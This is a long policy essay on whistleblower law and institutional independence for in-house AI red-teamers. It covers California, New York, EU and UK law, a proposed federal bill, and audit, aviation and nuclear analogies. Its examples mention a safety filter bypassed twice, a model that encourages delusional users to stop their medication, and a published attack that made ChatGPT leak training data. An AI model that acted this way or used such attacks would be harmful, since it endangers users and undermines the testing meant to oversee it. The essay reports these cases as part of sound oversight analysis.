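SB 53 widened what employees can report under the general law by giving developers new legal duties. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI believes that employees can now, for the first time, safely report that their company's public statements about its safety framework are wrong, but only to the authorities.

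For the red-teamer in the example, much depends on what her company has promised. If its framework requires effective safeguards before it releases a model that can help with biological weapons, she can argue that a filter she has beaten twice doesn't meet the requirement. If the framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk, as OpenAI's does, releasing the model may comply with it. She may also have no false statement to report ten days before launch, because the company may not publish a misleading system card until launch day.

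### Federal rules on secrets and investors

Two federal rules limit what a confidentiality agreement can do, although neither is about AI.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, which makes it broader than SB 53. An employer that leaves notice of the immunity out of a worker's confidentiality agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the act.

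The immunity would let the tester show a lawyer the attack itself, as long as she was seeking advice on reporting a suspected violation. It would not cover showing it to a journalist or an evaluator. It also does not excuse breaking into a restricted folder to get the evidence, or generally protect her from dismissal. Partly because of these limits, a lawyer is a sensible first recipient, since the lawyer can work out what the authorities need before any documents leave the company.

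The other rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors. Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones.

In July 2024, lawyers for anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. They said the company's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements made staff give up federal rewards for securities whistleblowers. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement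 terms from its departure process. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action against the company over the complaint.

If the allegations were accurate, the agreements were a serious problem even if OpenAI never enforced them, because the rule covers attempts to deter reports as well as punishment for making them. But the rule would help a red-teamer only if her finding was also about securities. A model's dangerous answer about a pathogen isn't a securities violation in itself, though it might become one if the company told investors that it sold no model without its testers' approval.

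This possibility is becoming more realistic as AI developers prepare to sell shares to the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. It wouldn't cover a tester whose only complaint is that the model is dangerous.

### New York's broader test

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will take effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with laws in California and Illinois, which also deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Legislators removed a whistleblower section from an earlier version of the bill, so employees will depend on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law.

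That law is better for most red-teamers than SB 53. It covers current and former employees and many individual contractors. They may report a suspected violation of law, or an activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough.

A New York tester can take her concern to a regulator, the police, a member of Congress or a state legislator. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first, as the tester in the example has done. If the company retaliates, a court can order it to reinstate her, pay her lost wages and, in the worst cases, pay punitive damages.

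Sayidali and colleagues write that state laws mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and they call New York the exception. Illinois has also protected some reports of substantial and specific dangers since 2025. But most of the largest American developers are based in California, and a tester who works in San Francisco can't normally choose to be covered by New York's law.

### European and British law

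The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and vendors' staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI regrets that SB 53 leaves out family members, because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

The directive covers breaches of EU law in particular fields, which since August 2026 have included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and to assess and reduce serious risks. Launching a model with a filter that doesn't work might therefore itself be a breach, whereas in California it would more likely be a business judgement. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

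A tester in Paris could go straight to the European Commission's AI Office, which has a confidential reporting tool, without using her company's channel first. She could usually go public only if she had reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or sometimes six. Exceptions include when there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, when an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, and when reporting to it would put her at risk of retaliation. With ten days left, she would need one of these exceptions, and a new route to a biological weapon could well qualify as an imminent or obvious danger.

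An employee who meets the conditions isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. An employee in San Francisco can also write to the AI Office, but a European right against dismissal may not help her much in a dispute with a Californian employer.

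Britain has no law like the AI Act, but its whistleblower rules suit this kind of finding well. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including agency staff and some contractors, who reasonably believe that disclosure is in the public interest and that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if they don't identify a broken law.

A worker may disclose information to the employer, a lawyer or a recipient on a government list. Each regulator on the list covers particular subjects, and none has general responsibility for dangerous AI models, so a tester at Google DeepMind in London might have trouble finding one that covers their concern. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters that the listed regulators cover.

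A worker can also tell a journalist, but this is riskier. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must usually have told the employer or an official recipient already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The disclosure must also be reasonable in the circumstances. A looser test applies to exceptionally serious failures. A tester whose managers overruled her would already have told her employer, but a tribunal might still ask why she had not tried a regulator.

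British workers have this protection from their first day, and compensation for a dismissal is uncapped. A contract can't remove the right to make a protected disclosure. A dismissed worker can ask a tribunal to keep her employment contract going until the full hearing, but must apply within seven days.

### Serious harm that breaks no law

Another version of the example changes one fact. In long conversations, the model encourages people with delusions to believe them and to stop taking their medication, instead of helping with weapons. The tester thinks some users will be badly hurt, and the executives still want to launch in ten days.

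This is the main gap in the law that applies to her. Several people might die, but separately and over months, so it is hard to call the danger a single incident. The model also isn't building a weapon, committing a crime or escaping control, so SB 53 doesn't protect her for reporting the danger itself. Section 1102.5 protects her only if she can identify a law the company has broken. She might find one, such as a consumer protection rule against misleading advertising, but her protection would then depend on her legal research rather than on how dangerous the model is.

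OnLabor, a blog on labour law, uses a similar example to compare SB 53 with a federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It covers violations of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI, and an employer's failure to respond appropriately when AI creates a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to people's health or safety. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, considers this last category particularly significant because other laws often protect only reports of conduct that is already illegal.

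| | S. 1792 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Who | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What | Violations of federal law, weak security around advanced AI, and failures to respond to serious danger |
| Recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and people working for the employer who have authority to act |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |

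The tester with the delusion finding would have a good claim under this bill. She has described a specific danger to public health, and she can argue that launching the model unchanged was not an appropriate response. The company could answer that it had added warnings and judged the remaining risk acceptable, but she would only have to show that her belief was reasonable, not that the company's judgement was wrong. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter, since a sincere belief can still be unreasonable.

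The wording covers a failure to respond to a danger but not the danger itself, which is a particular problem for red-teamers. When a tester first reports a danger, nobody has yet failed to respond, so a manager who fired her immediately might argue that she had not reported a violation. A second complaint, made after executives overruled her, would fit the definition much better. Congress could fix this by adding the danger itself to the definition.

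The bill would not cover every red-team finding. A model that draws secretaries as women is unlikely to pose a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, although a biased recruitment model might break federal discrimination law. The bill also would not stop a launch. A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days.

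The bill forbids an employer to punish someone for taking a reasonable concern to officials or managers. Companies may reasonably worry that a vague standard would turn ordinary disagreements about risk into lawsuits, since red-teamers are supposed to find alarming things and an employer needs to be able to reject some of their advice. The case for the bill is stronger on this point, because employers could still reject the advice. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

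The bill already prevents employers from using a contract to remove a worker's rights or force her into private arbitration before she seeks relief. AIWI wants Congress to add a ban, modelled on the SEC's rule, on agreements that discourage reports, and faster court orders for people who have suffered retaliation. It also wants the law to protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or are futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious.

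S. 1792 doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups urged that committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. The original bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has its own section on whistleblowers but would also suspend state AI laws for three years, so employees could gain federal protection and lose SB 53's in the same vote.

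### Whom the tester may tell

The table uses the biological weapon example again, with the same tester working in each place. She has already told her managers. "No" means that the whistleblower law would not protect her if the company punished her, not that she would be committing a crime.

| Recipient | California | New York | EU | UK | S. 1792, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes, the Attorney General or a federal authority | Yes | Yes, if the launch may breach EU law | Yes, if the subject is within the regulator's remit | Yes |
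| Legislator | Uncertain, except for evidence about a violation given to an official inquiry | Yes | Only if she meets the conditions for going public | Often, if she tells an MP | Yes, a member or committee of Congress |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | Only if she meets the conditions for going public | Only under the rules for wider disclosure | Usually no |
| Journalist | No | No | Yes, in an emergency or after an authority fails to act | Yes, under the rules for wider disclosure | No |
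| The public | No | No | Same as for a journalist | Same as for a journalist, but harder to justify | No |

California's SB 53 doesn't define "a federal authority". The phrase might cover a member of Congress, but a cautious lawyer would advise the tester to report to the state Attorney General instead. The Attorney General may pass the tester's report on to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, taking account of trade secrets and security.

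Outside evaluators are the strangest omission from the protected recipients, because they may be best able to check the finding. Many companies authorise their staff to talk to them, but the employee's protection then depends on the terms of that permission. S. 1792 protects reports to an individual "working for the employer" who appears to have authority to investigate, and an evaluator the company had hired to investigate an incident might just qualify. SB 53, by contrast, requires the internal recipient to be an employee. LawAI notes that SB 53 also doesn't protect evaluators if a developer retaliates against them for making a report.

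US federal labour law might protect a team that complains to journalists about excessive hours, just as it might protect a team that refuses to work them. But it is a poor basis for revealing that a model failed a weapons test.

The tester in San Francisco would probably be safest if she saw a lawyer first, then sent a short written report to a manager with authority over the launch, and then went to the Attorney General. She should describe the danger in the law's wording, identify any promise in the safety framework that the launch would break, and leave company files where they are until the lawyer has advised her. If she goes to a newspaper first, she may reach more people but will lose most of her legal protection.

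### The dismissals at OpenAI

The same four points help narrow the dispute over Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Whether California law protects them depends on facts that neither side has published. House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers" in the letter that Constantin describes, but that label has no legal effect.

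If Californian employment law applied to all three, section 1102.5 would cover them as employees. They might also count as covered employees under SB 53, because they worked on safety. That argument is easier to make for Korbak and Balesni, who studied whether people could monitor dangerous models, than for Wang, a programme manager, although her work on safety cases would support it.

What the dismissed employees disclosed is harder to establish. They would need to identify information that they reasonably believed showed a catastrophic danger or a violation of law. A general reputation for outspokenness isn't enough. Public accounts describe their concerns about monitoring and openness but don't clearly identify such a report before the dismissals. Their published letter can't be the protected report that led to the dismissals, because it came a week later.

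Whether a disclosure is protected may depend most on who receives it. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for the way he talked to METR, California's whistleblower laws might not help him even if his account is entirely correct, because an outside evaluator isn't on either list. His role as METR's technical contact could still show that the company had authorised the conversations and make its stated reason less believable. If he or the others had raised the same concerns with their managers, the law could protect those internal conversations, and they could argue that OpenAI punished them for raising concerns internally and used the outside contacts as an excuse.

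The three would then have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. If they did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from dismissing a covered employee for unrelated misconduct, so much would depend on the unpublished details of OpenAI's rules and how it applied them to other staff. The three still have time to sue, because California workers generally have three years to bring such a claim.

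## Ways to make in-house testers more independent

Whistleblower laws mostly help a red-teamer after the employer has already punished them. A company can act earlier by changing who may dismiss its testers, who reads their reports and whom they may talk to. Auditors, aircraft makers and nuclear regulators have worked under such arrangements for decades. Most of the useful evidence comes from those fields because AI developers have barely begun to try these arrangements.

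### Internal auditors and a line to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether their own company's accounts and controls work. Like in-house red-teamers, they criticise the managers who pay them. The chief auditor therefore reports to both an executive, who handles routine matters such as expenses, and the board of directors, which receives the findings. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, the board also authorises the chief auditor's appointment and removal, and meets the chief auditor without executives present. As a result, an executive who dislikes a finding can't easily keep it from the board or remove the chief auditor.

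The best-known success came in 2002 at the telephone company WorldCom. Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit, was looking into suspicious accounting entries when Scott Sullivan, the finance chief and her day-to-day boss, asked her to postpone the work. She went to the head of the board's audit committee instead. Within weeks the board fired Sullivan, and WorldCom admitted misstating about $3.8 billion of expenses.

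Despite such cases, many auditors still face pressure. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 North American chief auditors for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), and more than half said someone had told them at least once to omit or change an important finding. The survey did not cover their junior staff, who have less protection. Access to the board evidently doesn't stop executives from pressuring auditors, but it lets a determined auditor take the matter to the board.

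In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers set up an internal audit team to assess how the company manages risk, report to the board and take complaints from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits and that the team would add friction and cost.

A red team could have similar access to the board without becoming an audit department. The board would have to approve the dismissal of the team's head, who would meet privately with a committee of directors and could send it an urgent warning before a launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could take on this role with modest changes to its rules. No large developer appears to have published a rule giving the head of its red team this protection.

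The main objection is that directors may not understand the findings. A director can see that a company booked an expense in the wrong place because accounting has settled rules, but there is no such rule for how much help a model can give with a pathogen before it is too much. Directors can ask an outside evaluator to repeat the test, and delay the release until they have the result, rather than decide the question alone.

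Timing is a harder problem, because boards often meet only a few times a year, while a red-teamer may have only ten days. The arrangement also protects the head of the team rather than its members, so a junior tester whose boss sides with the executives gains very little from it.

### Aircraft engineers who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design in the United States, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing pays its engineers who do this work, but they act on the FAA's behalf when they approve part of a design. Unlike a red-teamer who refuses to sign a report, an engineer who refuses to sign can hold up delivery, because Boeing can't deliver the aircraft without approval.

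The system did not keep Boeing's engineers free from pressure. In a 2016 company survey of those who did this work, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The House transportation committee published these figures in its 2020 final report on the 737 MAX. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't prove that managers corrupted any particular approval, but the percentages are high for people whose role depends on being independent.

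Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The committee found that some engineers acting for the FAA knew of safety concerns during development but did not pass them on to the agency.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA now approves each of these engineers individually and assigns them advisers from its own staff. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid the engineers and advisers to talk to each other. A supervisor who harasses or interferes with an engineer can face a civil penalty.

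The changes seem to have helped, but not enough. In a 2021 FAA survey of a small sample of Boeing's engineers, about a third still described conditions that undermined their independence. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish engineers through their pay and their place in the queue for layoffs. This matters for AI companies because a tester who is safe from dismissal can still lose a bonus or a promotion.

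Critics of the system would prefer government employees to do the checking. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that this would take roughly 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. A government would also struggle to hire enough experts to test every advanced AI model itself, so using the developers' own testers is a sensible compromise.

A regulator could appoint red-teamers as its representatives, but unlike their counterparts in aviation, they would have no certificate to withhold, because American developers don't need a licence to release a model. Aviation also has detailed safety standards, so an engineer can point to the rule that a design fails. Without a licence and standards for AI, the most useful parts of the aviation system to copy are the right to talk to the regulator and the penalty for managers who interfere.

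### Recorded dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has formal procedures for employees who think the agency is making a mistake. An employee who disagrees with a document they helped prepare can decline to endorse it and attach their reasons, and managers must respond. For a more serious dispute, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". Three people then examine the case, one of them chosen from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager makes a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

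Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that vital equipment could survive an earthquake on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running, but Peck got a reasoned answer from people outside his chain of command, and the public could eventually read both sides' arguments.

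The same idea would help a red-teamer who objects to a company's conclusion. If four testers thought a model was safe to release and one didn't, the file sent to executives would include a page from the one who disagreed. An executive who approved the release could no longer claim to have been unaware of the objection. The company could also publish a short version of that page in the system card, with any dangerous details removed.

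A dissent doesn't stop the launch, and the effort of writing one should discourage trivial complaints, which may reassure product managers who object that testers would use the procedure to reopen every argument they lose. Testers' fear of using the procedure is a more serious problem. In 2018 an internal NRC study of reprisals recorded complaints from staff who believed that raising different views had damaged their careers. If this happens at an agency that has encouraged dissent for decades, a developer can't expect testers to trust a new form straight away.

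The NRC exists to make nuclear power safe and earns nothing extra when a reactor stays open, whereas an AI developer sells the model that its dissenting red-teamer wants to delay. A developer would therefore need to let an outside expert sit on the panel. It would also need to answer within days, because Peck's case took about a year and many models are out of date by then.

### What became of the "Right to Warn"

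*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024, asked AI companies to adopt four principles that would loosen duties of secrecy and reduce the risk of dismissal. No large developer appears to have adopted all four.

| Principle | Nearest commitment by a developer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement may ban criticism about risks, and no critic may lose vested equity | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped or narrowed their non-disparagement terms | Similar public promises from xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
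| Staff can anonymously reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous internal channels | The independent body |
| Staff may raise risks in public if they protect trade secrets | Anthropic rules out non-disparagement terms that discourage public safety concerns | Freedom from wider confidentiality duties |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks once other routes have failed | None found | The whole principle |

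Companies have done the most to adopt the first principle, which is the easiest for them to accept because it leaves confidentiality agreements in place. They have avoided the fourth, which would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish the company's confidential information.

This is a reasonable worry, because someone who loses an argument may sincerely believe that the process was broken. The letter partly answers it by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. It also says that the duty not to publish should apply once an adequate anonymous process exists. A company could make publication much harder to justify by creating a process that reaches people outside its control. So far, the companies have not created one, and they still require staff not to publish.

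### Protected contact with outside evaluators

Most of these problems would be smaller if red-teamers could show their findings to experts at other organisations. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers showed how risky this can be when the rules are unclear. Nolan notes that OpenAI was distinguishing permitted from forbidden sharing just as the industry was starting to invite outside groups in.

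US whistleblower laws generally don't protect such contact, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X that they probably shouldn't. His caution is understandable, because a private nonprofit isn't accountable to voters, and an employee allowed to send anything to any group that calls itself a safety organization could give away a model's design.

A narrower rule would avoid most of this danger. The company would name the evaluators staff may talk to and the kinds of information they may never share, such as customers' data. It would promise not to punish anyone for telling those evaluators anything else about a risk, even if it embarrassed a manager. Staff would know in advance what was allowed, which is what the three researchers asked for after their dismissal. The promise would need to be in the employment contract, because a company can quietly change a policy.

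Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six people at Anthropic, with company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement helps, but it isn't a promise that nobody will lose their job over such a conversation.

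METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. A red-teamer at Anthropic therefore now works alongside METR staff who can read much of the same evidence and publish an opinion on it. They could also notice if a summary for the board or the public left out an important finding.

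Critics worry about conflicts of interest and point to the failures of ordinary auditors, whose clients choose and pay them. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff. This addresses the concern about money, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and would lose its best source of information if the invitation ended.

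Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, a choice that will test this standard. Accenture agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and sell services built on the model. It is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

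Access is also of little use to people who don't know what to do with it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. In-house red-teamers could supply some of that expertise by showing the newcomers which attacks have worked before.

### The White House Accord

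In September 2026 the US government asked developers to adopt a simple version of several of these ideas. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft, which has one of the longest-established AI red teams, did not sign.

The text is about a page long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company agreed to:

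- Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, for example for dangerous biological or hacking abilities.
- An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both the internal and the outside auditors.

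These terms don't protect the internal team's members. They don't ban retaliation or specify who may dismiss the team's head. They require companies to empower the team but let each company decide what powers the team needs. They also don't guarantee that an employee can speak to the auditor or the committee without a manager's approval.

The board committee is still the most promising part of the accord for red-teamers, because it would give their findings a route past the executives who want to launch. Its value will depend largely on how companies organise it. If the chief executive's office combines all the reports into one favourable presentation, the directors will learn little more than they could have before. The accord would have been closer to ordinary audit practice if it had required the committee's consent to dismiss the team's head.

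*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed on. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim for the board committee to meet by then to review their compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

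A company could meet the December deadline without changing a red-teamer's position, for instance by renaming an existing group. It could also hire a friendly auditor. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm assesses controls it helped design. She is right about the gap, though stricter rules would probably bring business to her company, which sells accredited AI audits.

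The accord is voluntary, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start, and the text allows for its terms to become law later. Because the deadlines are public, journalists and investors can also notice more easily if a company has no auditor in January, though they will find it much harder to tell whether the internal team feels able to deliver bad news.

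### Reports from outside researchers

People outside a developer also find faults in its models, sometimes ones its employees have already reported. Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a three-part system for handling reports from outsiders in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

Researchers would report each flaw on a standard form, with the model version, the steps to reproduce the problem and the likely harm. Developers would run programmes that accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not just security holes, and would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. A central body would pass each report to every company that might have the same problem, since an attack on one model often works on others.

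The model is software security, where such programmes are routine. In an early AI example that also went well, researchers found in 2023 that ChatGPT would reveal pieces of its training data, including personal details, if they asked it to repeat a word forever. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. But they had no guarantee that the company would welcome the report, and Longpre and colleagues argue that less confident researchers keep quiet or post their attacks online.

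The system would give any one manager less control over an in-house red-teamer's findings. If someone outside the company reports a fault that a product team had already dismissed, the tester has independent support without having leaked anything, and the manager has to answer someone who can publish.

Developers may fear that they will receive too many worthless reports, many of them written by AI, and that some people will pose as researchers while looking for ways to cause harm. The standard form should help with the first problem, because staff can discard reports whose steps don't work. Clear limits on what researchers may do, such as a ban on opening other people's data, would help with the second. But the system can't help with a model that outsiders haven't seen, and red-teamers often need support most in the weeks before release.

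### Whether outsiders could replace in-house testers

If employees are so exposed to pressure, a government or a cautious customer might prefer to rely only on outside testers. Outsiders don't need the developer's approval for a promotion, and many can publish what they find. But they have less access and know less about how the company works from day to day.

| Tester | What they can usually examine | How the developer can stop them | What they can publish |
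|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red-teamer | Unreleased models, past tests and colleagues' knowledge | Reassignment or dismissal | What the company approves |
| Embedded evaluator | Many internal tools and records | Ending the arrangement | At Anthropic, their own conclusions with limited redactions |
| Evaluator invited before a launch | One model, for days or weeks | Refusing access next time | What their agreement allows |
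| Independent researcher | The public product | Closing their account | Almost anything, at some legal risk |

The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 support both sides. Outsiders revealed the posts on the German wiki, which an employee would have needed permission to disclose. But employees reportedly warned of poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research investigated only afterwards and had six days inside the company, which critics considered too little. An outsider with a week's access before a launch would probably not have noticed that nobody was watching the internal tests.

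Outside testing is therefore a poor replacement for in-house red-teaming, but it can make in-house work harder to ignore. Each quarter, an embedded evaluator could pick a sample of the red team's findings, including some that managers had rated as minor, and repeat the tests. Managers would not choose the sample, so one who had buried a serious result would risk exposure. This would take staff time and computing power, and the evaluator would need to see the original reports rather than summaries. A developer would have trouble justifying a refusal to show an auditor its own employees' findings.
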